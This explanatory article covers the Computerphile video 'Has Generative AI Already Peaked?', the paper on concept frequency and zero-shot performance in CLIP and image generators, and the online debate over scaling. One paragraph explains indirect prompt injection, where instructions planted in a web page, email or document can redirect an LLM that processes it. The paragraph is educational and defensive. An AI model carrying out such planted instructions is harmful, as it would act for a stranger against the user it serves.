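# Computerphile on Generative AI and the Debate over "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?"

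## Computerphile, Mike Pound and the technology his videos explain

Computerphile is a YouTube channel about computer science whose guests come largely from the University of Nottingham in England. On 9 May 2024 it published "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?", a video in which Mike Pound, a regular on the channel, discussed a new research paper on how much data AI models need. Generative AI means programs that produce new text, pictures, sound or video; ChatGPT is the best known. People shared the video widely as evidence that AI progress was about to level off. Distinguishing what the paper measured from what Pound said about it and what viewers concluded takes some knowledge of how the models work, much of which Pound covers in his other videos.

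The channel is a sister project to Numberphile, the mathematics channel produced by the video journalist Brady Haran. TheTVDB's *Computerphile* lists a welcome video from 15 April 2013 as the first episode. Sean Riley shoots and edits the videos, and Haran is the interviewer in some early episodes. The format is simple: an academic talks for a quarter of an hour and draws on old printer paper. A blog post, *Computerphile* (2017), put the audience at nearly a million subscribers that November. By 16 May 2025, vidIQ's *Computerphile YouTube Channel Stats* showed 2.53 million subscribers, 850 videos and about 224 million views. Under Computerphile's *How AI Image Generators Work (Stable Diffusion / Dall-E)* (2022), one viewer was glad to have found somebody on AI who "doesn't hype things up and isn't trying to sell me something". That kind of reputation probably helped a video with a sceptical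 title reach more people.

Pound is an associate professor in Nottingham's School of Computer Science and works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. In *Swift*, a short interview for a university blog, Earl (2022) asked him to describe his research in ten words or less, and he answered that he uses machine learning to quickly analyse biological images. Many of those images show plants. According to University of Nottingham's *Dr Michael Pound*, researchers all over the world have adopted his tools for measuring root systems. *Deep Machine Learning provides state-of-the-art performance in image-based plant phenotyping*, by Pound, Burgess and colleagues, applied neural networks to phenotyping, the measurement of a plant's physical traits. He also runs the third-year computer security module, according to his staff page, University of Nottingham's *Michael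 Pound*, and a large share of his appearances on the channel are about security. The paper he chose in May 2024 was about models that match and generate images, which are closer to his own field than language models are.

### Language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats the process. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

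This first and largest stage, called pretraining, uses a huge general dataset, usually from the web. Later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves, for instance by training it to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. To write a reply, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pound was discussing such systems before ChatGPT existed. "No, it's not Sentient" (17 June 2022) dealt with a researcher whom Google had put on leave after he apparently came to believe that his AI project was sentient. The title gives away Pound's view. In "Ch(e)at GPT?" (16 February 2023) he went through a University of Maryland proposal for a watermark, a hidden pattern in an LLM's output by which a program could later recognise the text as machine-made. (The channel's general introduction to ChatGPT, two weeks earlier, was by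 Rob Miles, who presents many of its AI safety videos.)

"A Helping Hand for LLMs (Retrieval Augmented Generation)", from 1 September 2024, starts with a limitation of pretraining. NYU's *Retrieval-augmented Generation* explains that an LLM doesn't have information that was missing from its training data, such as an organisation's private files or anything that happened after data collection stopped. Retrieval augmented generation gets around this by first looking up relevant documents, then adding the useful passages to the prompt alongside the user's question.

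The lookup depends on embeddings, which CLIP also uses. A network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Summify's *Vector Search with LLMs* (2026), a machine-made summary of a later video on the channel, gives an example in which the question "Why is the sky blue?" is at a distance of 0.2 from a sentence about the scattering of light and 0.94 from a sentence about bicycles having two wheels. The search program embeds the question, finds the nearest passages and passes them to the LLM. This requires no retraining, and a typing error in the question usually does little harm because the misspelt question still lands near the right passages.

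But feeding outside text to an LLM also creates a security risk. Computerphile's *Generative AI's Greatest Flaw* (27 February 2025) explains indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger plants an instruction in a web page, email or document, and an LLM that later processes that text for someone else may carry out the instruction. Pound compares it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website passes a visitor's typed text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. The two differ in that programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, whereas an LLM receives its user's request and the stranger's text as one run of tokens.

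The latest of these videos on misuse is "The Problem with A.I. Slop!" (14 November 2025). The programmer Willison, in *40 posts tagged "slop"*, defines slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". Researchers have suggested that more AI-generated than human-made content now appears on the web, and Pound discussed why this might be a problem. It is a problem for pretraining because companies gather their training text from the web, so unless they filter it carefully, new models will learn partly from the output of old ones.

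### Pictures out of noise

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or DALL-E 2, generates a picture from a written prompt. Pound had already tried one kind of synthetic imagery in "Is DeepFake Really All That?" (4 June 2021), where he swapped faces with his colleague Steve Bagley. The image generators of 2022 were far more flexible. He explained them on 4 October that year, and on 20 October he worked through the software itself in "Stable Diffusion in Code".

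These are diffusion models, which work quite differently from ChatGPT. Chalkdust's *What a load of noise*, a mathematical guide for beginners, explains that an LLM predicts the next word in a sequence, while a diffusion model starts with pure randomness and refines it into an image. Video Highlight's *How AI Image Generators Work (Stable Diffusion / Dall-E)*, a machine-generated summary of the first video, follows the order of Pound's explanation.

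Training starts from a picture, in Pound's example a rabbit. A program adds random noise to it in steps, on a fixed schedule, until only noise remains. The network receives one of these noisy pictures and its step number, and has to predict the noise in the picture. Subtracting the correct noise recovers the rabbit.

To generate a new picture, the program gives the network an image of pure noise. The network predicts the noise and the program subtracts it, leaving a poor first guess at a picture. The program then adds back slightly less noise than it removed and repeats the process. Each round starts from a slightly cleaner image, so each guess improves on the last. Generative adversarial networks, an older method, were hard to train partly because they produced the finished picture in one step, which is harder than improving it gradually.

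The network also receives an embedding of the user's prompt, which determines what appears in the image. A technique called classifier-free guidance makes the image match the prompt more closely. At every step, the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

The account simplifies in places. One viewer pointed out in the comments that Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed representation of the picture and only converts back to pixels at the end. Several others noticed a larger gap, which is that the account doesn't explain how a network learns to connect words with images. Pound returned to this in "How AI 'Understands' Images (CLIP)" on 25 April 2024, two weeks before the video on whether generative AI had peaked.

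### CLIP and the meaning of "zero-shot"

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) scores how well a piece of text fits a picture, but does not generate text or images itself. OpenAI released it in 2021, and Radford, Kim and colleagues describe how they built it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

They began by collecting 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list based mainly on words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which kept the most common subjects from dominating the dataset but didn't add images of subjects with only a handful of pictures online.

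CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence by measuring the angle between their embeddings. Before training, this angle is unrelated to how well the sentence describes the picture.

The program trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. It computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives about 1.07 billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs. It converts each image's scores into probabilities and penalises the networks more heavily the lower the probability of the true caption. It does the same for each caption across all the images. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the penalty, which raises the scores of real pairs and lowers the others. Over many batches,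 the vectors for pictures of cats and sentences about cats end up pointing the same way.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write each image's caption word for word. It learned slowly, because the same photograph can be captioned in many ways. Matching captions to images was a much easier task, and networks trained to do it learned to recognise objects several times more efficiently.

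To sort photographs into cats and dogs, the text network embeds the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", the image network embeds each photograph, and the program picks the phrase whose embedding is closer to the photograph's. Adding a third animal means adding a third phrase. The wording matters somewhat, because "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and one-word captions are rare in the training data. Using "A photo of a ..." instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test with 1,000 categories.

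This is zero-shot classification, in which the model sorts images without any training examples for that task. An ordinary classifier would first need many photographs that people had labelled "cat" and "dog". On ImageNet, CLIP got 76.2% right without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images, matching a well-known network that had trained on them. The best earlier zero-shot attempt had reached 11.5%.

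A good part of the later argument depends on the term "zero-shot", which is easy to misread. Researchers in computer vision had mostly used it for recognising categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues said openly that they were using it more broadly, for datasets on which the model had not trained. The model could still have seen many cats, because its 400 million captioned training images from the web contain a great many. A good zero-shot score could therefore come from a general ability to handle new things or from having seen many examples of the same thing in training, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

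OpenAI wrote in its original announcement, *CLIP*, that the model generalised poorly to images its pretraining data did not cover. On handwritten digits, about the easiest test in the field, its accuracy was 88%, compared with 99.75% for people. It was barely better than guessing at estimating the distance to the nearest car. It did very well at identifying makes of car and dishes of food but badly at identifying species of flower and variants of aircraft. Radford and colleagues suspected, but did not confirm, that these differences came mainly from how many relevant examples each dataset supplied.

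### The hope placed in scale

None of this did much to reduce the general optimism, because larger models kept doing better. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP across a nearly hundredfold range of computing power and found that performance on new datasets improved smoothly and predictably as computing power increased. LLMs had shown the same pattern. Optimists expected that adding more data and parameters would keep improving models' performance on tasks they hadn't been trained for.

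Support for this came from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements of how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that error in predicting text fell along smooth curves over many orders of magnitude, and that each doubling of the parameter count cut it by about 5%. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been using too little data, and that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and beat a model four times its size that had used the same computing power.

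Diminishing returns were therefore known well before 2024. A steady 5% gain per doubling means that each further gain requires twice as many parameters as the one before. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the error reaches zero, though they had seen no sign of this yet. Their curves also show the average error across all the test text, which can keep falling while the model stays bad at things that rarely appear.

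## The April 2024 paper: how much data a model needs to learn a concept

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), the paper Pound discussed in the video, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tried to measure how many pictures of something, such as a particular finch, a model needs before it can recognise it. An average error rate doesn't show this. The group, based mainly in Tübingen, Cambridge and Oxford, posted the paper online in April 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

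"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" examines whether models like CLIP and Stable Diffusion can handle new concepts or only those they have already met many times. Answering this requires counting the examples of each concept in the training data, because a zero-shot score alone doesn't show whether a concept was new to the model.

### Counting concepts

Most of the concepts are objects, such as a tench or a goldfish, but some are actions (brushing teeth) or scenes (an abbey). Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Seventeen of the datasets test classification, eight contain prompts for image generators, and two test retrieval, which means finding the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture.

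They then counted how often each concept appears in five pretraining datasets, which range from about 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. For the captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form and indexed the captions that contain it. For a concept with a name of several words, they looked for captions containing all of them.

Images can't be indexed by word, so the researchers used RAM++, a model that tags images with the things it detects in them. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag only when RAM++ assigned it a probability of at least 0.7. This strict threshold misses some real examples but lets in few false ones. Tagging the largest dataset, LAION-400M, took the equivalent of 2,070 hours on a single machine.

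Finally, they counted a pair towards "goldfish" only if the caption contained the word and the tagger also found a goldfish in the picture. The number of such pairs is the concept frequency. They compared this frequency with the performance of 10 CLIP models, trained on four of the datasets, and 24 text-to-image models, trained on the fifth.

### The log-linear trend

When they grouped concepts by frequency and plotted average performance against the logarithm of frequency, the points fell roughly on a straight line. As a formula:

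performance = a + b × log10(frequency)

In this log-linear trend, a is the performance on a concept with a single example, and b is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in examples.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 examples of a concept give 30% accuracy and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. Then 50% takes 10,000 examples and 80% takes 10 million. Going from 30% to 40% takes 900 more examples, while going from 70% to 80% takes 9 million more. "Exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this pattern of diminishing returns. The formula has no point where improvement stops, although accuracy can't exceed 100%.

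The measured values are less regular. The table gives the average classification accuracy that Udandarao and colleagues report for one CLIP design, ViT-B-16, trained separately on four datasets.

| Pretraining dataset | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
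| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rises along every row, by about 9 points per tenfold increase on CC-3M and about 6 on LAION-400M. It also differs a lot within each column. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 examples, the model trained on CC-3M gets 27.5% and the one trained on LAION-400M gets 61.3%. The comparison is rough, because different concepts fall into each cell and the datasets differ in quality, but it suggests that a model learns about a concept partly from everything else in its training data. Perhaps a model that has seen many birds learns a new kind of bird more easily. The formula compares concepts within one dataset, so it doesn't directly predict what happens when the whole dataset grows.

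The column for zero examples doesn't fully support the paper's strongest wording. Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main plots because the counts are noisy, but they report that the trend holds when the concepts are included. They also write that accuracy is significantly lower on zero-frequency concepts than on the rest. That is true for the three smaller datasets, but on LAION-400M accuracy is almost the same for zero examples as for one to ten, and a larger model, ViT-L-14, did slightly better with zero (60.4% against 58.9%). Either the strict counting missed many real examples or the models can recognise some things they have hardly seen, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

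The trend held for different prompts and different measures of retrieval, whether concepts were counted in captions alone or pictures alone, and for two variants of CLIP training designed to generalise better. Some lines dip at the highest frequencies. Udandarao and colleagues suspect this is because very common words are often ambiguous ("watch", "fly") or too broad, like "dog" in a test that distinguishes breeds.

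### Two controls

A common concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this resemblance might explain the model's higher accuracy. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and removed the 50 million samples most similar to the tests. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million did much worse overall, but its accuracy still rose with concept frequency in the same log-linear way. The similarity ranking used only ImageNet images, so near-copies of pictures in the other tests may have remained in the training data.

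They also examined models trained on SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The trend appeared there too, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of what people post online.

Both controls are reassuring, but neither tests the effect of raising the frequency of chosen concepts while keeping everything else fixed. The evidence is therefore still a correlation, and the paper offers no theory of why the relation should be log-linear.

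### The long tail

Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts form a long tail, occurring at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets.

Collecting another dataset from the web does little to change this. The correlation between concept frequencies in different datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though their makers gathered and filtered them in quite different ways. Doubling a dataset doesn't help rare concepts much either. A concept with 50 examples would then have about 100, a gain of 3 percentage points under the invented numbers above.

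Some things are rare in captions because people don't bother to write them down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, while only about 0.2% of captions are useful for learning about time. Time is also harder to learn from few examples. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, but a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

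Many pairs are also of little use for training because the caption doesn't fit the picture. The share of pairs whose picture and caption had no concept in common ranged from 5% in LAION-400M to 36% in YFCC-15M, whose images come from Flickr. When Udandarao and colleagues checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand, they got similar figures, 7% and 40.5%. Flickr users often write about the occasion instead of what is in the photograph.

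### "Let It Wag!"

Udandarao and colleagues built a benchmark called "Let It Wag!" to test models directly on 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and many species of bird and types of aircraft. The median concept had fewer than 100 matches in the pretraining data. The benchmark has about 130,000 pictures, spread evenly over the concepts, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They used only pictures from after January 2023 to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them.

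All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet. They describe the drop as up to 20 percentage points, but in their full results 26 of the 40 models lost more than 20. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 fell from 75.5% to 45.3%, and the worst drop was nearly 37 points. The best model, which had almost a billion parameters and a carefully filtered dataset, fell only from 83.4% to 71.9%.

The gap between ImageNet and "Let It Wag!" scores was smaller for better models. Among higher-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet went with 1.58 additional points on "Let It Wag!". The gap was also smaller for the larger of two models trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B. It was 24.8 points for the model with 151 million parameters and 16.6 points for the one with 2.5 billion.

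Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since many of the 290 concepts are birds or aircraft that look so alike that they would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. A better test is to change how often a model sees rare things. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. They sorted the training images into clusters of similar pictures, then drew fewer samples from large clusters and more from small ones, repeating pictures where necessary. The number drawn from a cluster was proportional to its size raised to the power 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplied only about four times as many samples.

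On LAION-400M, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 31.9% to 42.1% compared with random sampling, and accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 65.0%. With longer training it reached 45.5% on the rare concepts. An ordinary CLIP model of the same design, trained on the same dataset with about 36 times as many GPU hours, got 39.1%. (Part of the saving in computing power came from using smaller images.)

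So how much a model learns about rare things depends on how developers use their data as well as how much they have. But the gap didn't disappear. Using a better-filtered dataset, Liang and colleagues got a best result of 52.0% on "Let It Wag!" and 72.6% on ImageNet. On "Let It Wag!", OpenAI's original CLIP of the same design scored only 37.9%, while the much larger model that led the 2024 test scored far above 52.0%.

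### Image generators

The evidence on text-to-image models is weaker. The main plots for these 24 models use aesthetic scores, which automatically estimate how attractive a picture looks, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird can score well. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for automatic scores of how well the picture fits the prompt, but the human ratings they took from an existing benchmark were inconsistent.

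They therefore ran a small study of their own, in which Stable Diffusion generated headshots of 360 public figures and six participants compared them with real photographs. The more often a person's name appeared in the training captions, the better the likeness. Faces are a rather special case, however, because a name gives almost no information about what its owner looks like, so a model can't work out a person's face from images of other people.

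In another check, they used generated pictures of rare and common concepts to search a collection of real photographs. With three generators, the top result was correct 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the 25 rarest concepts than for the 25 most common. Some failures were obvious. For example, pictures meant to show an ocarina, a small wind instrument, didn't show one.

Later work on newer generators is consistent with this. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often concepts occur in natural images and in the output of four generators, and the mismatch tends to be larger for rare concepts. In *CuRe* (2025), Rege, Nie and colleagues tested systems including DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 on 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries. For banku, a dumpling from Ghana, a generator drew a bank when given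 only the name, and a man when given the name and the country. It drew a dumpling only when the prompt included the word "dumpling", and a Ghanaian rater found the result generic.

### New combinations of familiar things

Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts one at a time and acknowledged that they hadn't studied combinations. The omission is significant because "zero-shot generalisation" often means understanding a new combination of familiar things. A model that could do this reliably wouldn't need examples of every scene.

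Some of the same researchers followed this up in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). They tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects had each appeared in the pretraining data but never all together. The models found the right picture for a caption about as often as they did for familiar combinations, so they were recombining objects they had learned separately. Their success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, and the rarer object limited their performance. An object with a million examples paired with one that has 100 behaves like a pair with 10,000 each.

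Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and measured how much more often the two words occur together in captions than they would by chance. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object was 14 points lower for the most unusual pairings than for the most usual. Larger models only narrowed the gap from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely object into a real photograph lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. LLaVA, an LLM that receives images through CLIP, showed the same weakness when it answered questions about pictures.

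These results are probably compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues used ordinary photographs, in which even unseen combinations are usually plausible, whereas Qu and Xie looked for strange pairings.

Actions seem to be harder than objects. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, tested a model that matches captions to first-person videos of people in kitchens. When searching for a video from its caption, the model scored 24.3 out of 100 on actions whose verb and noun had appeared together in pretraining, such as cutting an onion. It scored 14.9 when both words had appeared in pretraining but never together, about the same as when one of the words was new. Among the pairs that had appeared together, more examples improved retrieval but didn't make the model better at distinguishing cutting an onion from washing one.

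### Language models

The paper did not test any LLMs, but it cites earlier studies that found comparable effects in text, including work by Razeghi and colleagues on numerical reasoning and by Kandpal and colleagues on question answering. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found that an LLM's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing the question is about.

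Udandarao and colleagues left open how model size affects the slope of the trend, but other researchers have looked more closely at the role of size in LLMs. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises log-linearly with model size too. *Predictable Confabulations* combines model size and topic frequency in one formula, which takes a weighted sum of their logarithms and passes it through an S-shaped curve. The formula fits four families of models. It implies that a larger model can make up for fewer mentions of a topic, and that accuracy levels off as it approaches the maximum, which a straight line can't reproduce.

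Making models larger has not solved the problem. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), describes persistent failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge even as average performance improves. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites studies in which larger models still do considerably worse on rare knowledge than on common knowledge. But these studies mostly test what an LLM can recall unaided. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that looking up the answer in documents works for obscure facts that the model can't recall.

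## The May 2024 video and the arguments it started

Computerphile's video brought the paper to a far larger audience under a much broader title. Udandarao and colleagues had studied how well models handle particular concepts, but "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?" is a question about the whole technology, including ChatGPT.

The channel's own description of the video was more cautious: "A new paper suggests diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models." A user called barsoap copied it when posting the video to Lemmy, a network of discussion sites similar to Reddit. The description was still inaccurate, because the paper is about the number of training examples, not the size of the model, and its strongest evidence concerns CLIP, which isn't generative.

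In their comments, viewers mention two curves from Pound's argument. On the exciting one, a model's ability grows faster than its training data, and on the logarithmic one, more data eventually costs too much for the accuracy it adds. He also discussed how some things are overrepresented in training data. One viewer recognised this from image generators that fall back on familiar subjects when asked for something obscure. According to these viewers, Pound thought the same effect might apply to other systems built on transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, but he also pointed out that the result doesn't rule out further growth in AI. None of them quotes him as predicting that progress would stop.

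### How the claim spread

Critics of AI companies had made similar arguments a month before the Computerphile video. On 8 April 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that making neural networks larger won't produce human-like intelligence, published a post about the paper called "Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The "never" in Marcus's title goes well beyond the evidence, since the paper doesn't measure general intelligence and covers only a few ways of training a model. On 10 April Zitron (2024) raised the idea of a peak in a podcast episode, *Are We At Peak AI?*, arguing that LLMs faced four problems that were all but impossible to overcome.

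Bill Benzon shared the video on 9 May, the day it came out, in a post on the blog New Savanna, *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?* (2024). The post reproduces the paper's abstract without comment. The abstract ends more modestly than Marcus's headline. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the key to zero-shot generalisation under large-scale training "remains to be found", which leaves open the possibility that somebody might find it.

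A week later, the France 24 programme Tech 24 took up the question. University of Nottingham's *Have we reached peak generative AI?* describes the item, dated 17 May, which named Pound among those asking whether the technology would keep getting smarter "given its exponential hunger for data". OpenAI and Google had both announced new AI assistants that week. The item also made the doubt conditional on there being no major breakthrough in the underlying models, which the video's title does not.

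Some people took the argument further. One forum user recommended the video to readers confused by the paper's title, and tentatively inferred that AGI was unlikely to arrive without significant algorithmic breakthroughs. The user was drawing a conclusion about what future methods would need from a study of existing methods.

In barsoap's thread on Lemmy, people disagreed about what the paper had shown. The first commenter thought it naive to conclude that LLMs had peaked because one way of improving them had hit a limit. They listed other ways, such as small models that run on a phone and match much larger ones, or pairs of LLMs that debate a question. barsoap correctly answered that the paper was about training data, not the number of parameters, though the commenter's mistake is understandable because the description refers to larger and larger models. Somebody else took the main argument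 to be that returns would diminish before general intelligence arrived, whatever techniques people used. When asked for proof, this person said it was a fair presumption from how models had improved so far. Another commenter objected that the result applied only to current techniques.

Others made claims that went beyond the paper. One called the current generation of models a dead end, and another put the peak as early as 2022. Two readings in sexy_peach's thread *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*, also on Lemmy, are more careful. The first is that the rate of development had peaked but performance hadn't. The second is that the paper is about the long tail, which models of this kind can't cover except at an impractical cost. This second reading is quite close to what Udandarao and colleagues found.

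### Rare concepts and future models

The paper's trend compares how well the same model handles common and rare concepts, while a forecast about AI progress compares next year's models with this year's. Progress from one year to the next could follow the same trend, but it doesn't have to.

The paper's own accuracy figures for CLIP show how far a forecast based on concept frequency can be from the actual result. LAION-400M has about 130 times as many image-caption pairs as CC-3M, so a concept with 50 examples in CC-3M would have roughly 6,700 in LAION-400M if its share of the data stayed the same. Someone with only the CC-3M results would forecast about 39% accuracy, based on concepts that common in CC-3M. The model trained on LAION-400M got about 71% on concepts in that range. Comparisons between the datasets are rough, but the forecast is more than 30 points too low, probably because it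 ignores what the model learns from the rest of the larger dataset.

The best defence of Pound's worry is that rare cases matter in practice. People want help with the bird they can't name, the unusual plant disease or the odd fault in a machine, and a model with a high average score may still do badly on these. The supply of data is also limited. If wormsnakes make up a tiny and fairly constant fraction of the web's pictures, getting ten times as many wormsnake pictures by general collection would take a web ten times as large. Developers can photograph wormsnakes on purpose, which is roughly what specialists like Pound do with plants, but doing that for every rare thing would be an enormous job.

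This defence supports a narrower claim than the title, namely that models will stay unreliable on rare things for longer than their average scores suggest. That seems right to the extent that developers rely on untargeted web data.

### From image models to generative AI

Most people who saw the video's title in May 2024 would have thought of ChatGPT, but the paper tested no LLMs. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, went further. Replying to *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*, a post linking to the video, the commenter wrote that the finding held at most for CLIP, whose weaknesses were already known and came from its training method, and that Computerphile hadn't mentioned this.

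This argument has some merit. CLIP learns by picking out the right caption from a batch. To match a photograph of a wormsnake with its caption, it often only has to detect a snake, since few other captions in the batch will mention one. Training therefore does little to teach it what distinguishes one snake from another until it has seen a lot of them. An LLM, by contrast, has to predict every word, including the name of the species. It can also learn about the wormsnake from one good encyclopedia entry, whereas a caption usually contains no explanation.

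"At most for CLIP" is a bit too strong, though, because the text-to-image models showed similar trends, although on weaker measures. That evidence isn't fully independent of CLIP, since early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text network to process the prompt.

The earlier studies of question answering gave Pound better grounds for suspecting that the pattern extends to LLMs. But the evidence applies much more strongly to recalling facts than to writing programs or solving equations, which depend less on whether the exact case appeared in the training data.

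### A curve without a peak

Under the log-linear trend, each equal gain in accuracy requires more data than the last, but the trend doesn't rule out further gains until accuracy reaches 100%. The paper therefore offers little support for the word "peaked" in the video's title.

Whether progress slows over time depends on how fast the inputs grow. In the earlier invented example, each tenfold increase in data adds 10 points. If developers increase their data tenfold every three years, performance rises steadily by 10 points every three years. If they instead add the same amount of data each year, the second year's addition gains 3 points and the eleventh year's gains 0.4. Observers would reasonably call the second case a plateau, although both cases follow the same formula.

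Logarithmic returns give steady progress when inputs grow exponentially, and in October 2024 at least computing power was growing that way. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, told Filan (2024) in *37*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, including the computing power used to train models.

But inputs can't grow exponentially for ever, and this is the sceptics' strongest point. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post written before that model existed, estimated that software improvements multiplied effective computing power by about 1.7 a year, better hardware by 1.3, and growing investment by 2.8 before ChatGPT and perhaps 10 afterwards. Its guess was that training GPT-5 would take 250,000 graphics chips and around 250 megawatts of electricity. A model ten times larger would need 2.5 gigawatts, and building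 the data centres and finding the power might take several years.

By those figures, if investment grows at the earlier, slower rate, effective computing power grows roughly 6.2-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 15 months. If investment stopped growing and the other two improvements continued, it would grow roughly 2.2-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly three years. Under logarithmic returns, progress would then continue at less than half its earlier speed, which is a serious slowdown but not a peak.

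Data is a harder limit than electricity because companies can build more power stations but can't produce another web's worth of data. The computing power needed for training also grows faster than the amount of data. Under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found for LLMs, a model trained on ten times as much text should have ten times as many parameters, so training it takes about a hundred times the computing power.

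Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, from November 2024, takes the moderate position. Its author found recent LLMs extremely impressive and expected AI to transform the economy, but thought that some sort of superintelligence might arrive more slowly than its proponents expected, and cited a Bloomberg report of a lull in LLM development. He also conceded that developers might get past the "data wall" by methods other than larger datasets. This is a defensible reading of the paper, and a much weaker claim than that generative AI has already peaked.

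The stronger wording still persisted. TheTVDB's episode list describes a February 2025 Computerphile interview with the Oxford researcher Jakob Foerster as being about what happens "after Generative AI plateaus", as if the plateau were certain to come.

### What a better method could change

Every model in the paper learned from captioned web images using one of a few established methods. The trend shows how adding examples affects performance under those methods, but it can't show how a different method would perform. Several commenters thought this was the decisive objection.

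One LessWrong commenter expected little slowdown towards AGI even if the paper was right. The commenter argued that foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses) were already nearly good enough, and that developers could build systems around them that check their own output, try several times and use more than one model on important steps. People similarly become reliable by double-checking. The commenter considered the data problem plausible unless somebody found a clever way to have AI label images and videos automatically, with a little human feedback, which could supply almost unlimited data.

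On Lemmy, barsoap disagreed that this kind of progress would be enough. barsoap saw OpenAI's steady improvements as refinements of the same approach and thought a system that could develop its own strategies for learning was still missing. Another user had pointed out that a baby can learn to recognise elephants from a single example, but barsoap thought this showed only that babies work differently. barsoap thought AI could get there, but not with current approaches.

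Neither side of that exchange mentioned that a logarithmic curve makes better methods unusually valuable. The flatter the curve, the more data a modest improvement in method replaces. When ten times the data adds 10 points, a new method that adds 10 points to every concept has the same effect as that extra data. Liang and colleagues later got about that effect on the rarest concepts by changing how they sampled the same dataset.

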